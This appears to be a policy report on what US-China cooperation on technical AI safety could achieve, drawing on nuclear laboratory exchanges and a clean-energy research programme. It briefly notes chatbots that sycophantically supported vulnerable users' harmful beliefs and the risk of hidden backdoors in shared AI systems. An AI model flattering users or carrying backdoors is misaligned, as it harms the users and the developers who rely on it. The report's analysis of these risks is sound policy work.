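# What joint technical AI safety work with China could achieve, judging by past science cooperation

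## The question and how the past cases are judged

Technical AI safety is the part of computer science and engineering concerned with making AI systems less dangerous and keeping them under human control. The United States and China build the most advanced AI systems, and Sheehan (2026) writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that both treat AI as critical to their contest for supremacy. Despite this rivalry, Americans and Chinese have worked together on the security of nuclear material, clean energy, infectious disease and particle physics since the two governments signed a science agreement in 1979. Britain has run its own programmes with China, including one on climate science.

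What could American or British researchers produce by working with Chinese researchers on AI safety? So little of this work has happened that nobody can answer directly, and the closest evidence is what older scientific cooperation programmes produced. The question became pressing in September 2026, when Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

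Supporters and skeptics of cooperation both cite history. Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, cites as a model the joint work by American and Soviet laboratories on nuclear material security and reactor safety while their governments remained rivals. A commentary in Force Distance Times (2024) dismisses the hope of cooperating with the Chinese Communist Party on AI as "a fool's errand", arguing that China makes repeated pledges at climate conferences but keeps building coal plants.

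Neither precedent fits very well. A climate pledge is a promise about national policy, and a government can break it while its scientists do good joint work in a laboratory. The Soviet precedent differs because American and Soviet scientists had little everyday contact. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries. That includes AI safety, where China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers. Individual scientists can clearly write papers together, so the open question is how much they could achieve through organised work that needs a budget, agreed access and permission. Joint programmes with China are better evidence on that question than either precedent.

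### Alignment, evaluation and verification

Alignment research is work on making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. One problem it addresses is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with whoever is typing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) lists recent incidents in which language models supported vulnerable people in harmful beliefs and plans. Researchers working on sycophancy try to specify what the model should do when a user is wrong, then look for a training method that gets it to behave that way. Such methods are easy to copy, and some also improve the model's general performance. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it towards the ones that scored well.

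Evaluation means testing a model to measure what it can do or how it tends to behave. One well-known test consists of software engineering tasks sorted by how long they take a human professional, from seconds for answering a question to minutes for writing a function and hours for implementing a complex protocol. Testers record how reliably the model completes each kind of task. The score depends partly on the testers' skill at getting the best out of the model, which the field calls elicitation. Adding the instruction to "think step by step" once raised language models' results on many tasks, and some developers later wrote it into their products' standing prompts. Techniques for measuring a model can therefore also improve it, which is a large part of why governments are nervous about sharing test methods.

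A verification mechanism is a technical procedure that lets one party check another's claim about an AI system or its hardware. If two countries agreed to limit the computing power that anyone may use to train a single model, each would want a way to confirm how much the other had used, ideally without touring its data centres. Verification checks a claim that somebody has already made, such as that a model learned from one particular dataset, whereas evaluation would try to find out what data the model learned from.

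"Verification" has two meanings, which causes some confusion. Engineers, including Casper and colleagues, use it to mean showing that a system meets its own specification. From here on, this report uses the broader sense adopted by Bucknall and colleagues, which also includes checking whether a state is keeping an agreement. Countries were already working on this kind of verification during the Cold War, when American and Soviet teams in the Joint Verification Experiment worked together on methods for monitoring nuclear tests. The results helped arms control negotiations.

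### Coordination, collaboration, cooperation

"Cooperation with China" can mean many things, so the terms need defining. Bucknall and colleagues, who acknowledge that scholars disagree on the definitions, use "cooperation" as the general word for both coordination and collaboration. In coordination, parties acknowledge shared views or agree on common goals, which they pursue independently and in parallel. In collaboration, they pursue a shared goal jointly.

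Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union reaffirmed their shared intent to steer AI towards its benefits but took on no joint task. For collaboration, they cite the American and British AI Safety Institutes, government bodies set up to test advanced models, which jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release.

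Coordination takes little effort and discloses little, but its effects are hard to establish because each signatory might have done the same without signing. Collaboration leaves more evidence of its effects, because at some point one side has to give the other's people access to a model, a test or a machine. Security objections start with that access.

Current proposals fall at different points between the two. Sheehan argues for "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own reasons and they exchange information on threats and testing; a binding agreement would be a bonus. This is mostly coordination, with limited sharing. The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* goes further and discusses a joint AI safety institute, with separate national grants and an annual conference as the weaker alternative. Xiao, in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China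 Cooperation Still Matters*, a piece from Tsinghua University in Beijing, asks for "joint discussions on AI evaluation and safety testing", which could become either.

This report covers technical cooperation. Officials could also discuss nontechnical topics, such as risk management frameworks or how to run a safety institute, which RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) judges less likely to speed up Chinese AI development. Technical cooperation therefore needs a stronger justification. Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks, including that it could advance a rival's AI capabilities or allow hidden backdoors in shared systems.

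### Five questions for every case

The past programmes differ so much in size and subject that a general verdict on each would be of little use. They can be compared by asking five questions about each: what did it deliver, what did each side disclose, who paid and who gained, how did the partners build trust, and what ended or narrowed the work?

A past case counts as having delivered if it produced something people could use afterwards, such as a measurement, a trained workforce, a working device or a technique that negotiators could write into a treaty. Meetings and memoranda do not count by themselves, because an announced agreement may not last. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, describes a 2015 agreement between the United States and China not to support hacking that stole trade secrets with the intent of gaining commercial advantage. The agreement depended on judging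 intent, which neither government trusted the other to do, and it was short-lived. It also matters whether the partners would have got the same result separately, though the evidence seldom settles that.

Judging disclosure in each case requires establishing what changed hands, because "sharing" can mean providing published findings, raw data, biological samples, designs, or access to a site. In the early 1960s, for example, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The subject was highly sensitive, but the early devices were simple enough that American experts could explain them without revealing anything important about the weapons.

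Officials worried about espionage at the IIASA, a research institute that brought the two Cold War blocs together, but it did only non-secret research and theft never became a major problem. The National Interest argues that the same would hold for AI, since most alignment research appears in journals anyway. That seems right for published research, but the argument does not cover elicitation techniques or tests of a model's ability to mount cyberattacks, where a government would often want to withhold the useful details.

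The benefits of joint work can go to people who didn't pay for it. American companies that set up joint ventures in China gained a foothold in the market and access to talent, but they also significantly boosted the Chinese technology industry, including semiconductors. Microsoft's research laboratory in China, which opened in 1998, is harder to judge. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, went on to found the Chinese AI company 01.AI. In 2015 a team at the laboratory introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced deep learning everywhere. Microsoft and China both benefited, as did all their competitors. That result came 17 years after the laboratory opened, so an assessment made when a programme closes will probably miss some of the largest gains.

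Sheehan considers trust in the other government's intentions both unrealistic and unnecessary at present. Talks can instead build confidence in the other side's understanding, because enough technical conversation makes it fairly obvious whether they have thought hard about a risk. A third possibility is to rely on procedure, which doesn't require goodwill. The Open Skies Treaty allowed members to fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, but the planes could carry only certified sensors of a fixed resolution, and the country below could inspect the aircraft beforehand or insist on supplying its own. Research programmes have usually depended more on personal acquaintance, which can make them quick to start but leaves them vulnerable when the individuals retire or lose their visas.

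A programme that somebody stopped is different from one that failed to produce results, so the way a programme ended can easily teach the wrong lesson. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended climate talks with the US along with several military and law enforcement dialogues. The suspension doesn't show whether the climate talks were any good. The emergency telephone line between the two countries' defence ministries, by contrast, failed while it was still in place. During the spy balloon incident of 2023, the US Secretary of Defense tried to use it and the Chinese military did not connect the call. ITER, the fusion reactor that several rival powers are building together, is a case of delay. It was nine years behind schedule but still going when Bucknall and colleagues wrote about it in 2025.

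Politics can be an excuse for a programme's end as well as an explanation, so this report checks what the programme was producing in the years before it stopped. A political ending matters for AI even where the science was going well, because a joint AI project would face the same kind of crises over Taiwan and the same legislators, probably with less patience on all sides.

### Who wrote the evidence

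Much of what is known about these programmes comes from accounts by the scientists who travelled, the agencies that funded the work, and the officials who negotiated the terms. These participants know things that outsiders cannot, but they also have careers and friendships tied to the work, and agencies seldom publish reports admitting that they wasted money. Critics have their own biases, and many had no direct experience of a project.

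Kimmel, a former US diplomat, asked two groups to rate twelve possible topics for a US-China dialogue on AI safety by value and feasibility. One group was seven former American officials who had negotiated with China, and the other was six participants in unofficial expert talks on AI safety, known as Track 2 dialogues. Both groups thought cooperation valuable. The former officials rated only two topics above 50 per cent for feasibility, nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software, while the Track 2 group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. This is weak evidence that standpoint affects judgement, because there were only thirteen respondents, found largely through one person's contacts, but the difference is in the direction one would expect. It is unclear which group has the better judgement, because the officials had sat through many failed dialogues,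 but few of those were about AI.

The AI literature has the same problem, though it is less visible. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the Singapore Consensus, including staff of Alibaba, Huawei, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the document is a product of cooperation as well as an argument for it. It describes research on managing AI's risks as often an area of mutual interest, citing Bucknall and colleagues. The claim may still be right, but Ben Bucknall, Sören Mindermann, Yoshua Bengio and Fazl Barez worked on both documents, so the two are closer to one source than to two independent ones.

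The same caution applies to the older programmes. A published measurement, a budget line or a piece of installed equipment is stronger evidence than a participant's recollection that relations were warm. The most useful testimony comes from insiders who admit that something went badly and critics who grant that something worked.

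## Exchanges between US and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories

In the 1990s the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, worked with Chinese weapons scientists on guarding nuclear material against theft and on checking whether states comply with arms control treaties. No other joint programme with China came as close to military secrets, which makes this one a hard test of whether rivals can work together on safety without helping each other build weapons. Joint projects ran from 1997 until early 1999, when an espionage scandal in Washington stopped them. Civilian institutes continued part of the work for more than a decade and achieved more than the laboratories had.

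*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) gives the fullest history of the programme. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, helped start the programme and spent years trying to revive it, so he is defending his own work. But he also reports several things that count against the programme, and other participants confirm much of the outline of his account.

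### Yang Fujia's invitations

In July 1978, six months before the United States and China established diplomatic relations, a Chinese delegation visited Los Alamos to hear about fusion, lasers and nuclear physics. One of its members, the physicist Yang Fujia of Fudan University in Shanghai, gave a talk about the surface of a 2,500-year-old sword. Yang already had a friend there, Ray Nix, whom he had met when both were young researchers in Copenhagen. He also had close ties to China's nuclear weapons programme, though hardly anyone knew this at the time. For the next sixteen years he brought weapons scientists from the two countries together, mainly by inviting them to visit.

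Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, lectured at Fudan in 1980. When Yang asked him to come again, Agnew agreed on condition that he could see Lop Nur, the nuclear test site in China's north-west, and in 1982 he became the first Westerner to go there. He walked through the tunnels, told his hosts he was interested in geology and took home pieces of rock for Los Alamos to analyse. Five more Americans followed in 1990. Their hosts knew that only two of them were full weapons scientists. The other three had links to American intelligence. The visitors learned about the depth and geology of the tunnels, which the United States could hardly have done any other way. This information later allowed it to estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026).

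During Agnew's visit, Chinese specialists asked for help with permissive action links, the weapon locks whose basic designs the United States had given Moscow two decades earlier. Agnew took the request to Washington, but Department of Energy officials refused it, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty forbade such help. That reading is doubtful, since the treaty's ban on assistance concerns countries without nuclear weapons, and China had tested its first in 1964. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has tried to explain why Washington helped Moscow but not China. In 1994 Hecker and his colleagues suspected that China had since got help with the locks from Russia. If they were right, the refusal only delayed China's access to the technology and left its weapons less secure for some years.

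Other exchanges did not involve weapons. Chinese physicists spent long periods at Los Alamos's particle accelerator, and from 1984 the Department of Energy trained Chinese specialists in safeguards, the measurements and records that show whether any nuclear material has gone missing. By July 1994 five of them had completed extended stays at American laboratories. Hecker writes that they laid the foundation of China's safeguards system, starting with the two nuclear power plants the country then had. If so, their training was probably among the most worthwhile parts of the exchanges.

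### What Washington allowed

By the early 1990s the American government also wanted contact, because it hoped that China would sign a treaty banning all nuclear tests and suspected Chinese organisations of supplying Pakistan's nuclear programme. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Hecker's laboratory began helping Russian weapons institutes keep track of their plutonium and uranium, and he wanted to know whether China too was at risk of losing track of its own.

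In February 1994 Yang brought senior figures from the Chinese weapons programme to all three American laboratories. They asked to see the Nevada Test Site in return for the American visit to Lop Nur, but the Department of Energy, which owns the laboratories, refused. Hecker went to China in March and found that safety and security practices at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian research centre near Beijing, were lax or non-existent. In October he travelled to Mianyang in Sichuan, the main site of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear weapons. Yang had advised him by fax to decide whether he was coming as a scientist or as an official, with "no mixing". As a scientist he could deal with the academy directly, but as an official he would have to go through the defence commission in Beijing.

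Hecker found his hosts candid, but they left things out. They told the Americans that China needed a few more tests before a ban took effect, to make its weapons safer. That same week the academy set off a nuclear device at Lop Nur without mentioning it. Hecker now cites research by Hui Zhang of Harvard, who found that this test was meant to prove the principles of more advanced warheads. Zhang dates a major safety improvement, explosives that are hard to set off by accident, to a test in July 1996.

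Formal permission for a joint programme had come in July 1994, when Robert Einhorn, a deputy assistant secretary of state, asked the Department of Energy to set up contacts between the weapons laboratories and their Chinese counterparts, according to *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998) by Nancy Prindle, who managed the China projects at Sandia. Einhorn wanted to begin with arms control and nonproliferation, meaning efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and left room for other subjects case by case. Hecker insists that the idea came from the laboratories, which had been arguing for it since the spring. Their directors sent the Chinese academy a proposal in January 1995, and the academy accepted.

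The scientists soon had to get every topic approved in advance by an oversight group of officials from the State, Energy and Defense departments, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the National Security Council and the White House science office. The group allowed work on protecting and accounting for nuclear material, technology for monitoring it, verification of a test ban, related atmospheric science and, later, export controls.

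In October 1994, the Chinese academy had asked to cooperate on eight topics, including lasers and fusion, shock waves, computational physics and neutron scattering. Only one concerned safeguards and proliferation. Hecker had hoped that basic science would build enough trust for the two sides to move on to the safety of nuclear weapons. He blames the narrowing of the exchanges for the loss of the close ties that the visits had created.

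Washington's caution is understandable, though, because shock-wave physics, laser fusion and large simulations also help a country keep its warheads reliable once it can no longer test them. The academy's scientists had told Hecker's group that they were preparing for that. Governments face the same difficult choice about whether to share AI safety methods that also improve a model.

### Two years of joint work

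At its peak, the programme paid for the equivalent of only two full-time scientists at each American laboratory, according to Marco Di Capua, a Livermore physicist who worked on it, writing in *The Cox Committee Report*, a Stanford University essay collection (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999). Each country paid its own costs, whereas the United States funded Russian institutes under a separate and much larger programme.

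Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. In August 1997 American scientists explained to the academy how their laboratories help the government decide which nuclear exports to control. Eighteen people travelled 28 hours from Mianyang to attend. China issued new regulations on nuclear export control that same week. Prindle quotes an academy representative who concluded that its scientists knew the critical technologies and "the government has to listen to us". The US embassy valued the workshop because the embassy had no other access to the military side of China's nuclear industry.

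China held some things back. In 1996 the Americans proposed that both sides analyse tremors from mining explosions, to help test-ban monitors distinguish mine blasts from nuclear tests. The academy replied that this lay outside its field. The Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which had run China's nuclear tests, feared that the data might let the Americans work out how powerful past tests had been, a reasonable fear given what Agnew had done with his rocks.

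The main product was a demonstration at the Institute of Atomic Energy in the summer of 1998. Hecker places it in June, but Di Capua dates its opening to 21 July, and Prindle, writing shortly beforehand, also expected it in July. The two sides equipped a vault that held real nuclear material. The Chinese provided the room, the material and instruments for measuring the material without altering it. The Americans provided security sensors, a computer to control entry and alarms, and software to keep accounts of the material. The sensors guard against break-ins, while the measurements and accounts can reveal an employee removing small amounts over time.

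Scientists from both countries also wrote a guide to the technology in English and Chinese. The programme only just met the standard of leaving behind something that people could use, because it had shown Chinese officials how a complete system worked but no working plant had yet adopted one. Late in 1998 the organisers planned more ambitious steps: to apply one of the techniques at a Chinese fuel factory, and to begin seismic work with the Northwest Institute, which had turned down the earlier proposal.

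### The Cox Report

In June 1998 the House of Representatives set up a select committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican congressman, to find out whether two American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. In October the committee extended its inquiry to the weapons laboratories because a Chinese agent had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan in 1995 with a document containing information on the W-88, a warhead that American submarines carry. The committee completed a secret report in January 1999 and published a declassified version on 25 May.

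Its members charged that China had stolen design information on every thermonuclear warhead then deployed on American ballistic missiles, and on the neutron bomb. They were vaguer about the laboratory exchanges, writing that Chinese visits made it easier to target American weapons scientists, that Chinese scientists had misled their hosts about their objectives, and that the US government had never definitively assessed the exchanges' risks and benefits.

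Di Capua took this as an accusation that the exchanges were a pipeline for nuclear secrets. The passage he quotes does not go that far, because it describes opportunities and intentions but identifies no secret that anyone passed on through the programme. The test during Hecker's visit suggests that the charge of misleading the Americans has some merit. The complaint about the missing assessment also has some merit, although the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky pointed out in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation* that the committee did not attempt to weigh costs against benefits either.

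By the time the public version appeared, the press had made the affair a national scandal. On 6 March 1999 The New York Times reported that China had stolen nuclear secrets from Los Alamos. Two days later the government announced that it had dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Chinese American scientist at the laboratory. Prosecutors charged Lee with moving huge amounts of restricted information to an easily accessible computer and persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement, but they never charged him with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling information, and the judge apologised to him. The newspaper later admitted that it had not been sceptical enough of its government sources. Hecker calls Lee's security violations egregious but maintains that nobody has ever proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

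A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah gave the Director of Central Intelligence a more careful assessment in April 1999. It found that China had obtained classified information on American warheads through espionage, including basic design information on the W-88, and that this had probably sped up parts of its weapons research by showing which paths were worth following. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It saw no evidence that the information had affected the weapons China had deployed. It also asked for a separate assessment of laboratory contacts with China and Russia, and noted that these contacts could be valuable for nuclear safety and nonproliferation.

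Hecker fairly summarises this last point as advice not to throw out scientific contacts. But in a passage that Johnston and colleagues quote, the panel also listed meetings with foreign scientists among the possible sources of China's knowledge, alongside espionage, conferences, publications, press leaks, declassified documents and China's own research. It said it could not determine how much each had contributed.

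Panofsky, who wrote the chapter on nuclear weapons in the Stanford assessment, argued that the committee's evidence consisted mainly of one agent's document, which did not establish where a leak had occurred. He and his colleagues also thought it extremely unlikely that stolen information would let China field a new generation of warheads without testing them. Lewis Franklin, a retired intelligence specialist who also contributed to the assessment, observed that the committee took up the nuclear allegations only in its last two months and gave them about 35 of its report's 900 pages. He also rejected the Chinese ambassador's claim that China did not conduct espionage at all, calling it false and deliberately misleading.

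Di Capua's chapter describes how the laboratories had tried to protect themselves. Besides the oversight group in Washington, a steering committee from the three laboratories supervised the work, and the US embassy in Beijing had to approve each visit to China. Counterintelligence staff monitored the work, checked the backgrounds of Chinese visitors, warned American travellers about attempts to draw information out of them, and questioned them on their return. The Americans travelled as a group, brought their own interpreters and spoke English even if they knew Chinese. Chinese visitors could not enter areas where classified work took place, except the director's office, which protocol required them to visit.

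Di Capua was defending a programme he had helped to run, and having rules does not prove that everyone obeyed them. The dates are stronger evidence for his case. The agent handed over the W-88 document in 1995, before the workshops began in 1996, so the workshops cannot have been its source. It is harder to rule out the looser visits of the 1980s, which these controls did not cover.

### Who stopped the programme

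Participants and observers disagree about who ended the work. Medeiros (2001) writes in *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus* that the Clinton administration halted it. Hecker writes that the Chinese government ended contact because of the Cox Report, but adds that American agencies and Congress were also strongly discouraging it.

China pulled back first, and that order of events explains most of the disagreement. In February 1999, after the White House had released some of the committee's conclusions, the Northwest Institute told the Americans that the seismic work would have to wait. The Institute of Atomic Energy postponed a visit by American officials. Sha Zukang, China's senior arms control diplomat, cancelled plans to attend a meeting at Sandia, saying that the presence of a Chinese official at a weapons laboratory would only inflame passions further.

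The American ban came later, after the public version of the report was released, and barred the Department of Energy from contact with Chinese weapons laboratories for two years. Medeiros notes that the Chinese were by then equally uninterested in meeting. After NATO accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade that May, Beijing suspended almost all official talks on nonproliferation until July 2000, so the laboratories might well have had to pause their exchanges even without Cox's committee.

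### Two words in a letter

By 2003 relations had recovered, and the September 11 attacks had made both governments more concerned about nuclear terrorism. In January 2004 Hecker met Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese academy, who wanted to resume technical cooperation. Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons agency, had already written that the United States was willing. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw Chinese nuclear weapons research, wanted a new letter stating that past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial".

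Brooks could get the Bush administration to agree to the word "legal" but not to "mutually beneficial", because the Cox Report had convinced officials that the United States could not have benefited. After several attempts in 2005 and 2006, he told Hecker that the Chinese would just have to get over it. Barack Obama said during his 2008 campaign that he favoured resuming the exchanges, but his administration would not put Qian's two conditions in writing either.

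Hu told Hecker why the general would not give way. Ordinary Chinese people knew very little about their country's weapons programme, and many believed the American story that its scientists had relied on stolen designs. Scientists who had regarded themselves as national heroes found that even friends and relatives doubted them. A statement from Washington that both sides had benefited would have helped to restore their reputations. This explanation rests on private conversations as Hecker remembers them, and the Chinese government may have had other motives. It is still a good reason for the two sides in any joint AI programme to agree at the start on a public account of what each expects to gain, before either has to defend the programme at home.

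The academy also had less to gain from a revival than the Americans thought. Hu said that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related subjects, while the rest maintained nuclear weapons. Hu wanted cooperation in basic science, partly because it would let China improve its research more cheaply.

China's weapons scientists had also been working with Russian institutes since the early 1990s, and were still doing so in 2020. Hecker found a great deal of joint work in Russian publications on science relevant to nuclear weapons, but very little on security, safeguards or export controls. When the American programme ended, China therefore lost the partner most interested in safety, while its exchanges with Russia on weapons-related physics continued.

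### Civilian work after 1999

China let its civilian institutes resume work with the American laboratories, and in 2005 the two countries held a second demonstration of nuclear security technology at the Institute of Atomic Energy. The Chinese took longer to become interested in terrorism. When Hecker raised the subject in 2004, his Chinese colleagues said it was not a problem in China, and he needed several visits and workshops to persuade them otherwise.

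With the 2008 Beijing Olympics as a deadline, both governments improved security for radioactive sources kept near the venues. A terrorist could pack such sources around ordinary explosives to contaminate a city. Hecker reports that the work covered 11 facilities at eight sites, while Pregenzer (2011), in *Technical Cooperation in U.S. – China Relations*, counts seven sites. Teams also removed thousands of sources from 13 sites. This is the clearest practical result of the exchanges, because dangerous material that had been poorly protected was either better secured or removed.

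The most substantial product is the Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security in Beijing. The two governments signed a memorandum on it in January 2011, and it opened on 18 March 2016. It has training facilities, analytical laboratories and areas for testing security equipment, and it serves other countries in the region as well as China. Arian Pregenzer, a senior scientist at Sandia, wrote during the design phase that the test facilities would largely follow Sandia's own. The Americans could share these designs fairly safely because equipment such as fence sensors helps protect reactors in both countries without improving warheads.

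*Ten Years of Successful Bilateral Cooperation on Nuclear Safeguards and Security* (Peterson, Therios and colleagues, 2015) is the partners' joint account of the work. Its authors included staff of both governments' nuclear agencies, so its favorable judgment is not independent evidence of success. Hecker says that China's work with the International Atomic Energy Agency was also essential to the country's progress, so the United States cannot take all the credit.

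It is unclear how far the improvements reached China's weapons sites. Hecker writes that security improved greatly at all Chinese nuclear sites because the weapons academy could learn from the civilian institute, but elsewhere he admits that the Americans are not sure how much the military side adopted. The second statement is more plausible, since the programme's direct link to the academy had ended by then.

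### Talks without laboratories

Hecker moved to Stanford University in 2005 and found that as a professor he could again meet the academy's scientists. After 2013 China severely restricted their foreign travel, so most meetings took place at Stanford's centre at Peking University. For nearly ten years, until the pandemic interrupted the meetings, participants worked through scenarios for attacks with radioactive material and discussed nuclear forensics, the methods for tracing such material to its origin. Both sides brought younger specialists.

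They also shared what they knew about North Korea. Hecker had visited the country seven times and seen its nuclear sites, to which the Chinese had almost no access. The Chinese could compare North Korean progress with the early years of their own programme. Hecker believes these discussions improved both governments' assessments, but concedes that his briefings in Washington had little effect on policy.

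Track 1.5 talks, unofficial meetings of experts in which officials also take part, had a similar record. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency spent about $5 million over 15 years on such talks about nuclear policy, according to a paper from Livermore's Center for Global Security Research (CGSR). It stopped paying in 2019, after Chinese participation had declined and China had still not agreed to an official dialogue. Brad Roberts reviewed the talks for CGSR in 2020 and, according to Hecker's summary, concluded that they had improved each side's understanding of the other's doctrines, terminology and view of the risks, but had not produced sustained policy change or significantly reduced mistrust. Roberts recommended more regular meetings, clearer government support and a sharper focus on practical ways to reduce risk.

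Official talks have been no more durable. In July 2024 China postponed a new round of arms control consultations, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US*, suspects China had other reasons, because earlier meetings had been disappointing.

### What China learned

Hecker still thinks that cooperating in the 1990s was right and that the reaction to the Cox Report damaged American interests. The United States lost one of its few ways of learning about China's weapons complex, and early talks about weapon safety and verifying a test ban. China modernised anyway, and Hecker now judges its weapons research competitive with America's in most of the technologies for maintaining warheads without testing. He puts its arsenal at perhaps 600 warheads. He advises Washington to protect the technologies where it still leads, and to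 put more effort into staying ahead than into slowing China down.

Hecker's account of what the Chinese visitors wanted is less reassuring than he seems to intend. He argues that they cared more about how American laboratories worked than about particular weapons secrets. They and the many Chinese scientists who trained in the West learned how Americans ran experiments and tested computer models against the results. The academy then rebuilt itself along similar lines and opened its own graduate school. Hecker offers this as evidence against the popular belief that China succeeded mainly through theft. A security official could reply that this knowledge was more valuable than stolen secrets, and that fences, escorts and lists of approved topics were never designed to stop people from learning it.

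The lab-to-lab programme can only have contributed a little to that transfer, because it employed a handful of people on a few narrow subjects, while Chinese students came to American universities in great numbers. But the official's point would apply more strongly to a large AI project in which Chinese researchers spent months alongside a leading American team. They could learn a good deal about how that team chooses experiments and recognises promising results, even if they never saw a model's parameters or training code.

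## The US-China Clean Energy Research Center

The US-China Clean Energy Research Center (CERC) was a programme in which American and Chinese universities, government laboratories and companies worked on cleaner coal power, vehicles and buildings. Presidents Barack Obama and Hu Jintao announced it in November 2009, and research began in 2011. It was much bigger than the nuclear exchanges, supporting about 1,100 researchers in the two countries by the end of 2015.

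The main risk was commercial, since carbon capture and car batteries involve few military secrets but the participating companies had patents and trade secrets that a Chinese competitor could use against them. Companies also own most of the leading AI models, so it is useful to know what these firms were willing to share with Chinese partners when both governments encouraged it.

### How the partners organised the work

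Steven Chu, the US energy secretary, signed the founding agreement in Beijing with the heads of China's science ministry and energy agency. The agreement, titled *Protocol between the Department of Energy of the United States of America*, had each government pay only for its own country's researchers unless the two agreed otherwise for a particular project. The signatories committed to peaceful, non-military uses of the results. Chu and his Chinese counterparts chaired a steering committee that was supposed to meet every year.

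The two governments promised at least $150 million over five years, split evenly between the countries, according to the USC U.S.-China Institute's *Fact Sheet* (2009). Companies and other partners were to provide about half of the total.

The Center consisted of three consortia, on coal, vehicles and buildings, each with a lead institution in each country. It had no building of its own. West Virginia University and Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan led the work on coal, for example, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California led the American side of the buildings research. Members included Ford, Dow Chemical and Huaneng, a large Chinese power company.

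In traditional scientific cooperation, institutions work separately and then share their findings. The U.S.-China Clean Energy Research Center's *Researchers' Guide to Intellectual Property and Technology Transfer* (2016) contrasts this with the Center's aim of having Americans and Chinese plan and carry out projects together. It is hard to tell how often they did. Joanna Lewis, a Georgetown University professor who studies energy cooperation with China, told a congressional commission in *Hearing on U.S.-China Clean Energy Cooperation* (2014) that the Center had 88 projects, almost all of them joint. The Center's *CERC Annual Report 2013–2014* refers to only 58 joint projects. The two counts may be based on different definitions of "joint".

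### Who would own the inventions

American companies worried that they would lose technology to their Chinese partners, and the negotiators tried to settle ownership before research began. They wrote the basic rules into an annex to the Protocol, which is based on the two countries' 1979 science agreement. Each consortium then negotiated a Technology Management Plan, a contract that set out in more detail who could use and license the results. Under the annex, partners could not start work on a project until they had agreed on a plan for it.

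This took a long time. The leaders of the coal consortium signed their research plan in January 2011 but did not sign their Technology Management Plan until August, and the two governments endorsed it on 23 September, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Agreement on The Technology Management Plan* (2011). That was nearly two years after the presidents' announcement. The other consortia adopted nearly identical plans, and any organisation that joined later had to accept the same terms.

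Participants kept all rights to their background intellectual property, meaning whatever they owned before the project or developed outside it, and had no obligation to license it. The Center advised them to describe this property in writing before the project started and have their partners acknowledge the description, so that its origin would be easier to prove later. Owners who wanted to share their property could sign a separate licence on commercial terms.

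Different rules applied to inventions made during a project. If the inventors all came from one country, their employer normally owned the invention but had to negotiate in good faith over a non-exclusive licence for participants in the other country, which would leave the owner free to license it to others as well. If inventors from both countries made it in a jointly funded project, their employers owned it jointly. Each could exploit it in its own country, and they had to agree on what to do elsewhere.

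If engineers at the University of Michigan and Tsinghua University had jointly invented a battery sensor with the help of software that Michigan had written years earlier, Michigan would have kept the software. Michigan could have licensed the sensor to American carmakers, and Tsinghua could have licensed it to Chinese ones, but neither university could have sold the rights in Germany without the other's agreement.

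Each side also had to tell the other promptly about new inventions. Either could ask to delay publication, normally by no more than six months, while it secured its rights. The institutions involved in a dispute were supposed to talk first, after which the annex provided for binding arbitration under United Nations rules. Lewis considers such a provision rare in research agreements, but this one was limited because a dispute could go to arbitration only if both sides consented.

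Improvements to background property were the most awkward case. If a Chinese engineer improved an American company's software during a project, the improvement belonged by default to the engineer's employer. The American company could try to get the rights by contract, but the Center's guide warned that such clauses could raise problems under Chinese competition law. The US Patent and Trademark Office also saw a possible conflict between Chinese law and the science agreement over who owned improvements to licensed technology. The Department of Energy replied that the annex already took both countries' laws into account.

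### What companies shared

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the Center after a congressional commission complained about unclear results and the risk of losing intellectual property. GAO's *U.S.-China Cooperation* (2016) is the most useful account of the first five years because the people who wrote it had not worked in the programme and had no reason to flatter it.

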